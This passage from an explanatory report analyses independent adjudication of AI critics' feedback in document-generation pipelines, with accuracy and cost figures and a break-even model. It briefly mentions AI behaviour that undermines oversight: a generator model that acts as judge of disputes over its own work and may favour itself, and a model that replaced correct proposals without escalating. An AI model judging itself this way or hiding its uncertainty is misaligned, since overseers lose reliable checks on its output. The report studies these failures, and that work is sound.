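The comparison loop, in which a model judge decided what to act on and when to stop, reached 68.1%. Part of the gap may come from the criticisms themselves, because each system ruled on those its own critics had raised, and PaperJury's critics were more accurate. Experts confirmed 84.7% of the major criticisms they checked from PaperJury and 66.3% of those from the other loop. To compare the adjudicators alone, the researchers would have to give both the same criticisms.

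The test also didn't measure how much it helps to take the decision away from the model that wrote the draft. People had written the papers, so no model ruled on criticism of its own draft.

The 87.2% agreement on dropped criticisms looks surprisingly high compared with the 36% of "incorrect" verdicts that a second scientist confirmed in the study by Kim and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that PaperJury's critics raised more objections that were plainly wrong, such as claiming that two passages contradicted each other when they agreed. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 94%. In most of the cases where the experts disagreed with a drop, they thought the independent adjudicator had dismissed a real fault that the system could have fixed.

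Expert agreement with a system's decisions to drop criticisms doesn't show what share of valid criticisms the system loses. Suppose a system drops 100 criticisms and 13 of them are valid. If it upholds another 400 valid criticisms, it has lost 13 of 413, or about 3%. If it upholds only 27, it has lost 13 of 40, or about a third. Experts would agree with 87% of the drops in both cases. To calculate the loss, researchers also need to know how many criticisms the system dropped and how many valid ones it upheld.

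### What the trial contributes

The researchers also removed parts of PaperJury one at a time and ran each version on six of the papers. When a single model judgment replaced the trial's defence and jury, agreement with the experts fell from 88.1% to 72.8%. The system still found almost as many of the real faults, so the loss was mainly in the rulings.

This is decent evidence that the trial helps, though six papers is a small sample. It doesn't show which part of the trial matters, because the defence, the separate jurors and the vote count were all removed at once. Several jurors without a defence might have done nearly as well.

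Removing the fixed routing rules lowered agreement to 80.6%, even though models then ruled on more of the criticisms. Having models rule on every minor criticism may therefore make the verdicts worse as well as slower.

A correct ruling can still lead to a harmful edit. PaperJury checks whether each proposed edit reaches outside the intended passage, breaks a reference, or changes a central claim. These checks blocked 17.0% of the proposed edits in the main test. Of the 161 edits that went through, experts considered 4 unsafe, compared with 19 of 172 in the loop with the model judge. Removing the checks in the six-paper test raised the share of unsafe edits from 2.9% to 18.1% but barely changed agreement on the verdicts.

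### A third party that is sometimes the generator

*TriAdReview* sends a critic's suggestion to a judge only when the generator rejects it. The generator, DeepSeek v4 Pro, writes technical documents such as software designs and security audits. One critic, running on agnes-2.0-flash, looks for poor engineering choices, and the other, running on mimo-v2.5-pro, looks for ways the design could fail. The judge can side with the generator or the critic, or impose a compromise, such as keeping a feature but adding a security check.

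Over 25 runs, the system settled 212 disputes:

| Ruling | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generator upheld | 123 | 58.0% |
| Compromise | 57 | 26.9% |
| Critic upheld | 32 | 15.1% |

The design allows some self-adjudication, although the researchers say it prevents it. When DeepSeek, the generator, rejects a suggestion from agnes, mimo judges the dispute as a third party. But when DeepSeek rejects a suggestion from mimo, DeepSeek is also the judge, because the rule only requires that the judge differ from the critic. The rule should also have excluded the generator, and agnes could have judged these cases.

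The published totals combine both kinds of dispute, so they can't show whether DeepSeek favoured itself. Comparing how often each judge upheld the generator would give a first indication, though the two critics may raise suggestions of different quality. Nobody checked which suggestions were valid, so the 58.0% could reflect sound refusals, a bias towards the generator, or both.

DeepSeek was also the main scorer of the finished documents. By its scores, the full system improved security audits by 27.6%, code by 20.8% and architecture designs by 15.6% over the generator alone. Scores for proposal reviews barely changed (−0.8%), and those for requirements analyses fell by 7.5%. The overall gain was 10.1%. When mimo scored the same documents, the overall gain was 2.7%, which was not statistically significant. Mimo isn't a neutral scorer either, since it was one of the critics and judged some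 of the disputes.

In the requirements analyses, a critic told to challenge everything proposed cutting parts that the document needed, including a module for analysing customer sentiment in real time. The documents shrank by 17% on average, and their completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. The system offers some protection when the generator wrongly dismisses a criticism, but if the generator accepts a bad suggestion, no judge reviews it. PaperJury avoids this by adjudicating every major substantive criticism, whether or not anyone objects to it.

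The critics in *TriAdReview* also saw only the first 3,000 characters of each document, so they could easily complain that something was missing when it came later. A judge needs the whole document to catch this mistake. Besides the judge, the full system had a second critic and an extra round of revision, so the gains on the other tasks may have little to do with adjudication.

### Answer, critique, judge

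A single critique and a separate judge may be enough for some tasks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming and logic problems. A second copy of the model agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge received only the first model's defense of its answer.

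The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where it helped, it raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 14 to 16 percentage points with the main prompts. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks its claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was present. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could test both conditions before deploying a judge.

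Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, which suggests that a developer can often skip the generator's reply, at least when the judge has the full problem. The reply should matter more when the generator has information the judge lacks, such as why the user wanted a shortcut.

### Written reasons and appeals

A system can also let the generator rule first and require a written reason for each dismissal. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) describes a way to check such reasons in disputes about scientific hypotheses. A separate model breaks a critique into individual demands and labels each one "answered", "conceded", "partial" or "dropped", without deciding who is right.

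This check would probably catch a generator that restates an objection and then repeats its old answer, as the executor in the Argonne pipeline did. A generator that gives a confident but wrong reason would still pass, so written reasons are most useful when someone can overrule them.

An adjudicator can also compare the objection with the reply. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the adjudicator scores both sides and upholds one only if its score leads by a set margin. Otherwise it labels the dispute "unresolved", and a developer could use that label to trigger a second hearing.

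In an appeal, the critic can contest a dismissal, which is easier when the first ruling is explicit. In *DIAGPaper* (2026), an agent playing the author of a paper checks each criticism against the full text, labels it valid, partly valid or invalid, and rates the strength of the evidence in the paper. A developer could let the critic contest any of these labels. PaperJury's instruction file instead adds a separate check after the trial that looks for wrongly dropped criticisms and revives them, even if the critic hasn't objected.

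Agarwal's project shows why a unanimous dismissal shouldn't always be final. The reviewing agents all rejected a suspected flaw in lcms2, a library that manages colours in images. The finding was later revived and turned out to be a real vulnerability, now listed in the public register of security flaws. One case doesn't show how often appeals succeed. A critic that appealed every dismissal would send the whole workload to the second judge, so it makes sense to require appeals to cite new evidence or a specific mistake in the first ruling.

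### Referral to a person

Some systems leave the final decision to a person from the start. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), which helps scientists write papers, model reviewers can flag unsupported claims and recommend changes, but the person responsible for the manuscript decides. The system records each approval, rejection and override, so someone else can later check which warnings that person dismissed.

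Other systems refer only some cases, so what triggers a referral matters a lot. Ali's reviewers could escalate whenever they couldn't verify a comparison, but neither model did in any of the 288 reviews. The tasks supplied all the necessary figures, so the models may have had little reason to escalate. Still, Mistral replaced every correct proposal without escalating, which suggests that a system shouldn't rely on the model to detect its own uncertainty.

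A fixed rule is safer. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) used disagreement between independent judges as a trigger for further examination. Of 484 assessments with two judgments, the procedure referred 236 (48.8%), and expert review settled all of them. The researchers caution that these figures don't show how many of the original judgments were wrong.

Checking for disagreement also misses errors that the judges share. It would have missed the OpenSSL flaw, because all ten reviewers endorsed it. A rule based on missing evidence could catch some of these cases. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (2026) adds a step that withholds a verdict when the system's own records provide no basis for one. A developer could send those cases to a person, along with a random sample of unanimous dismissals.

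## What does independent adjudication cost, and when is it worth paying?

At late-2026 prices, a model's ruling on one criticism costs from a hundredth of a cent to a little over a dollar. An expert's ruling takes about seven minutes. The price often matters less than how often the critic is right and whether the generator can fix a fault once it has to try.

### The ruling and the rest of the pipeline

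*TriAdReview* reports that its full system costs $0.117 per run, about seven times the $0.017 for a single model. The extra $0.10 pays for two critics and two rounds of revision as well as adjudication. Dividing the whole $0.10 by the about 8.5 disputes in each run gives 1.2 cents per ruling, so adjudication alone must cost less than that.

The paper also divides each system's cost by its quality score, which gives $0.0045 per point for the full system. That average includes the 23.8 points (out of 50) that the generator earned alone. The full system added 2.4 points, so each extra point cost about 4 cents, nine times the published figure. By the second scorer's marks, it added 0.8 points, at about 12 cents each.

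PaperJury's tests come closer to measuring how long a ruling takes, because Wang and colleagues timed their six-paper test with and without the trial. The trial added about 15 minutes per paper, an 11% increase from 2.18 to 2.43 hours, and raised agreement with experts by 15 percentage points.

Fifteen minutes is probably a slight underestimate of the time the trial adds. The version without a trial happened to run for more rounds (3.17 on average, against 3.00), which made it slower. The trial added about 7 minutes per round, or 22 minutes over three rounds. With only six papers, a gap of a few minutes could also be due to chance. Time is also a poor measure of token use, since five jurors voting simultaneously take as long as one but use five times the tokens. Wang and colleagues give a token count only for the whole system, 6.76 million per paper.

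### What a model's ruling costs

For a long document, most of the cost is reading. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured an AI reviewer that was given a whole scientific paper. It read 122,541 tokens and wrote 2,902, which cost $0.41 in total, including $0.37 for reading. A simpler reviewer that saw only a shortened paper read 6,517 tokens and cost about a cent.

An adjudicator that checks an objection against the full paper needs to read about as much as the first reviewer did. The table applies that reviewer's token counts to the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and to OpenAI's listed prices for its GPT-6 models. The last column shows the cost if the provider has already stored ("cached") the paper from an earlier request, which makes it much cheaper to read again. This cost excludes any storage charge.

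| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | First ruling on a paper | Each later ruling on that paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $1.37 | $0.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1.10 | $0.14 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.27 | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.014 | $0.003 |

A model that reasons at length before it rules would cost more. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) allows its adjudicator, GPT-6 Astra, up to 128,000 output tokens per call. A ruling that used all of them would cost $6.40 for output tokens alone.

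One way to spend less on each ruling is to put all the criticisms of a draft into a single request, but this reduces the cost by less than it reduces the number of requests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judging each criterion separately with judging a whole list at once. For one model, separate judgments took 4.9 times as many requests but cost 1.8 times as much, or 2.4 times without caching. The paper's main explanation is that a judge writes something about every criterion either way.

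Another way to cut the cost is to send the adjudicator only the disputed part. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes an auditor that looks only at the points where several agents' reasoning diverges. It used 973 tokens per case, 45% fewer than the 1,762 used by a judge that read everything. The saving in money would be smaller, about 31%, because the auditor wrote more and output costs five times as much as input on every model in the table above. The risk is that the extract leaves out the passage that settles the dispute.

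Elaborate procedures can cost far more than any of this saves. *CyberJurors* (2026) simulates a court for disputes between online shoppers and sellers. Across 100 cases, the simulation used about 623,000 tokens per dispute, while a simpler debate among AI judges used about 9,200. At GPT-6 Sol's input price, the court costs $1.25 per dispute and the debate costs 2 cents. The court was the most accurate method compared, and it also examined images, which the cheaper debate may not have done.

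These figures will soon be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens. GPT-6 Luna now costs half that. Prices for top models have fallen more slowly. Fable 5.2 costs $8, while its predecessor cost $10.

### What an expert's ruling costs

The scientists who worked for Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on 3,868 ratings, including second opinions, an average of 7.3 minutes each. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, each rating cost about $7.30. That is five times the cost of the first ruling by GPT-6 Astra in the table and about 500 times the cost of the one by GPT-6 Luna.

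Those 7.3 minutes include rating significance and evidence, filling in a survey, and a share of the time spent reading the paper. A scientist who only had to decide whether a criticism was correct would need less time per criticism. But each scientist rated about 35 criticisms per paper, over 4.3 hours, so the reading time was divided among many criticisms. If reading took one of those hours, an expert who had to read the paper to settle only two disputes would need about 71 minutes, or 36 minutes per ruling.

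When a system combines models and people, the people can account for most of the cost. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) studies software that turns questions into database queries. Judging 1,000 queries cost $0.10 with a small model on rented hardware and $30 with Claude Opus. The paper also describes a panel of three models that costs $31 per 1,000 queries and sends a person the roughly 10% on which the models disagree. Assuming two minutes per case and a wage of $60 an hour, reviewing those 100 cases would take 3.3 hours and cost $200.

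### Delay

Waiting for a ruling also delays the work. Developers can pay less for a slower ruling or more for a faster one. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, background requests to several current models cost 30% less if the customer can wait up to two hours and 40% less if they can wait up to eight. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast. The discounted service is suitable for a report due in the morning, but too slow for a programmer waiting at the screen.

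Delay depends on both the amount of text generated and how many steps have to wait for earlier ones. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, the pipeline generated about a third fewer tokens than the shared discussion, but it took longer on the second-hardest level of problems (795 seconds per problem against 668). On the hardest level, which has only 15 problems, it took 2,021 seconds against 519. The researchers attribute this to sequential turns and more frequent calls to the evaluator that checks submitted answers. By the same logic, adding jurors who vote at the same time should cause little delay, while an appeal has to wait for the first ruling.

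### The break-even rule

Adjudication is worth paying for when

*extra valid criticisms acted on × chance of repair × value of a repair*

is greater than

*extra invalid criticisms acted on × average damage from each + cost of the rulings*

The costs on the second line should include delay and any revisions the rulings cause beyond those the generator would have made alone. An adjudicator that upholds 90 criticisms causes no extra revisions if the generator would have acted on the same 90.

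An adjudicator can make a generator try again, but it is easy to forget that the new attempt may fail too. In the Argonne pipeline, only 15.1% of the changes after a correct flag were right.

*Precise but Uncoupled* defines a similar measure, the number of answers that review repairs minus the number it damages, per 1,000 reviews. Its published rates imply a net gain of about 19 answers for the pipeline and 56 for the discussion. The measure gives repaired and damaged answers equal weight and leaves out the cost of producing them. Both choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but in a product, breaking one payment system could do more harm than correcting a hundred captions does good.

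### A worked example

Suppose a critic raises 100 criticisms and an independent adjudicator rules on every one that the generator dismisses. The example rests on these assumptions:

- **Critic and generator:** the critic's precision is 86.1%, and the generator acts on 33.6% of valid and 19.9% of invalid criticisms. These are the Argonne pipeline's rates, which count any flag on a wrong answer as valid.
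- **Adjudicator:** it upholds 85% of the valid criticisms it sees and 15% of the invalid ones. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.
- **Repair:** the generator obeys every ruling, and 15.1% of the changes it makes in response to valid criticisms remove the fault.
- **Damage:** every invalid criticism acted on spoils something, and this costs as much as a repair is worth. This is deliberately pessimistic.

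About 86 of the criticisms are valid and 14 are invalid. The generator dismisses 57 of the valid ones and 11 of the invalid ones, so the adjudicator rules on 68. It restores 49 valid criticisms (85% of 57) and 2 invalid ones (15% of 11).

At a 15.1% chance of repair, the 49 valid criticisms lead to 7.3 repairs. Subtracting 1.7 cases of damage (the 2 above, before rounding) leaves a net gain of about 5.7. If experts make the 68 rulings at 7.3 minutes each, they need 8.3 hours, or about 1.5 hours per net repair. That much time is justified for a fault that would have invalidated a medical study, but not for a clumsy sentence.

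If Fable 5.2 were the adjudicator and read the full paper afresh for each ruling, the 68 rulings would cost about $75, or $13 per net repair. This assumes that the model's rulings would be as accurate as the expert's, which a developer would need to test.

Better repair would help more than faster rulings. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Flash-Lite fixed 12 of the 24 wrong answers it changed after criticism from gpt-oss-20b. If half of the changes in the example succeeded, the 49 restored criticisms would lead to 24 repairs, and the experts' time per net repair would fall from 1.5 hours to 22 minutes.

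### When the critic is usually wrong

The result changes completely if only 30% of the criticisms are valid and everything else stays the same:

| Per 100 criticisms | Precision 86.1% | Precision 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Valid criticisms dismissed by the generator | 57 | 20 |
| Invalid criticisms dismissed by the generator | 11 | 56 |
| Rulings needed | 68 | 76 |
| Valid criticisms restored | 49 | 17 |
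| Invalid criticisms restored | 2 | 8 |
| Repairs, if 15.1% of changes succeed | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Cases of damage, at worst | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| Expert time | 8.3 hours | 9.2 hours |

The adjudicator is just as accurate as before, and most of the criticisms it restores are still valid. But it does more harm than good, even if its rulings are free, because every invalid criticism it restores causes damage, while most of the valid ones don't lead to a repair.

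The same assumptions give the precision *p* at which free rulings would break even:

*p × 0.664 × 0.85 × 0.151 = (1 − p) × 0.801 × 0.15*

The left side is the number of repairs per criticism. It is the product of the share of criticisms that are valid, the share of those the generator dismisses, the share of those the adjudicator restores, and the chance of repair. The right side is the equivalent product for damage. The two sides are equal when the critic's precision is about 59%, and this adjudicator would be harmful with a less precise critic. If half of the changes succeeded, the threshold would be about 30%.

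The result depends heavily on the assumption about damage, and the evidence on it varies. Flash-Lite acted on three mistaken rejections, and each ruined a correct answer. In the Argonne pipeline, false alarms that changed the answer seem to have left the final answer wrong about 40% of the time (8% ÷ 20%). In one of Bui's coding tests, only about one in 16 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's unnecessary edits broke a working requirement. The imprecise critic still does more damage than repair at 40% (3.4 against 2.6), but the adjudicator comes out ahead at one in 16.

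A real adjudicator may also be more lenient than the assumed one. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.4 accepted 94% of the valid criticisms and 36% of the invalid ones, counting only those on which two scientists agreed. At those rates, it would restore about 19 valid and 20 invalid criticisms from the imprecise critic. Disputed criticisms are probably harder to judge than those the scientists agreed on, so the true result could be worse.

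The two columns also assume that the generator's behaviour stays fixed. A generator paired with a bad critic might learn, or be instructed, to dismiss more of the criticism, so developers should measure these rates on their own system.

### Which criticisms to rule on

An adjudicator that rules only on dismissals, as in the example, saves about a third of the rulings with the precise critic. With the imprecise critic, it rules on the wrong criticisms. The generator in that case acts on 24 criticisms, 10 valid and 14 invalid. An adjudicator that ruled on those 24 instead of the 76 dismissals would block 12 of the invalid ones and lose only 1 or 2 of the valid ones. This would take 2.9 hours of expert time and prevent up to 12 cases of damage.

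A reasonable policy is therefore to check dismissed criticisms when the critic is usually right and accepted ones when it's usually wrong. With the precise critic, checking accepted criticisms too would block about 2 invalid ones but also about 4 valid ones. Whether that helps depends on how much harm an invalid criticism does when acted on, compared with how much good a valid one does.

Ruling only on serious criticisms can save more time. Suppose that 30% of the 68 dismissals concern serious faults, and that repairing a serious fault is worth ten times as much as repairing a minor one. Ruling on just those 20 or so dismissals would take experts 2.5 hours, instead of 8.3 for all 68, and still capture about 81% of the value (3 ÷ 3.7).

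PaperJury's rules for selecting cases have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues removed them, the time per paper rose from 2.43 to 3.49 hours. The rules therefore save about an hour per paper, roughly four times what the trial adds, without making the verdicts worse. But someone has to decide which criticisms are serious, and experts often disagree. The generator shouldn't decide, since it could avoid a ruling by calling a criticism minor.

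A system can also start with several inexpensive judges and pay for a stronger one only when they disagree. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each label a case independently, and GPT-6 Astra decides only if their labels differ. In the database study, the three-model panel reached a kappa of 0.79 on the cases it decided itself, against about 0.7 for any single judge. Part of that improvement comes from passing the hardest cases to people. The panel costs about 300 times as much as the small model alone, so a developer who has already tested the small model on similar queries may not need it.

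### Checking a random sample

A developer who doesn't know whether the generator dismisses much valid criticism can have an expert rule on a random sample of dismissals. Reviewing the sample directly fixes very few errors, but it shows whether a full adjudicator would be worth the money.

The number of rulings needed for a given margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

*n = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²*

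If about 10% of dismissals are wrong and the developer wants to know the rate to within 5 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138 rulings, which take about 17 hours at 7.3 minutes each. The number is highest, at 384, when half of the dismissals are wrong. It hardly depends on the total number of dismissals, so at a 10% error rate 138 rulings are enough even for a system that dismisses a million criticisms. For a system that dismisses only 200, ruling on all of them would make more sense.

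The formula assumes that the rulings are right. Suppose 10% of dismissals are wrong, and the person checking them upholds 85% of valid criticisms and 15% of invalid ones, like the adjudicator in the example. That person would report that 22% of the dismissals were wrong (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15), more than double the true rate. Most of the dismissals reported as wrong would actually have been correct.

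If the checker's error rates are known, the developer can correct for them:

*true rate = (reported rate − 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.15)*

This correction turns 22% back into 10%. Kim and colleagues used a correction of this kind when an AI judge compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms to decide whether the two in each pair made the same point. They first labelled 164 pairs by hand and found that the judge correctly classified 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the non-matching pairs.

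Correcting for errors makes the estimate less precise. To get back to a margin of 5 points, the sample would have to grow from 138 to about 540, which would take an expert 65 hours. GPT-6 Sol could make 540 rulings for about $150, even if it read a full paper for each one. It may therefore be better to let a model rule on the larger sample and have experts check some of its rulings to measure its error rates. Uncertainty about those error rates widens the margin further, and disagreements among experts limit how well the rates can be measured.

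### Other ways to spend the money

If the critic is often wrong, replacing it may be more worthwhile than adding an adjudicator. In the experiment with Flash-Lite, switching from self-review to gpt-oss-20b removed nearly all the mistaken rejections and used about 1,300 more tokens per problem. A low-priced critic can still be poor value. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, doubled the token count per problem without changing a single answer.

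When something can check the result, the generator can also simply try again. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, a single model with up to three attempts, and a hint after each failure, solved 78.8% of the problems using about 48,000 tokens per problem. The pipeline solved 85.2% using about 400,000. The paper reports that the pipeline used 1.34 million tokens for each extra problem it solved compared with a model that gets only one attempt. Compared with the model that can retry, it used about 5.5 million.

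Moving from the pipeline to the shared discussion used nearly the same number of tokens, about 5.4 million for each additional solution. At GPT-6 Luna's output price of 50 cents per million tokens, that costs $2.70. A developer would gladly pay this to avoid an error in a bridge design, but probably not to get one more homework answer right.
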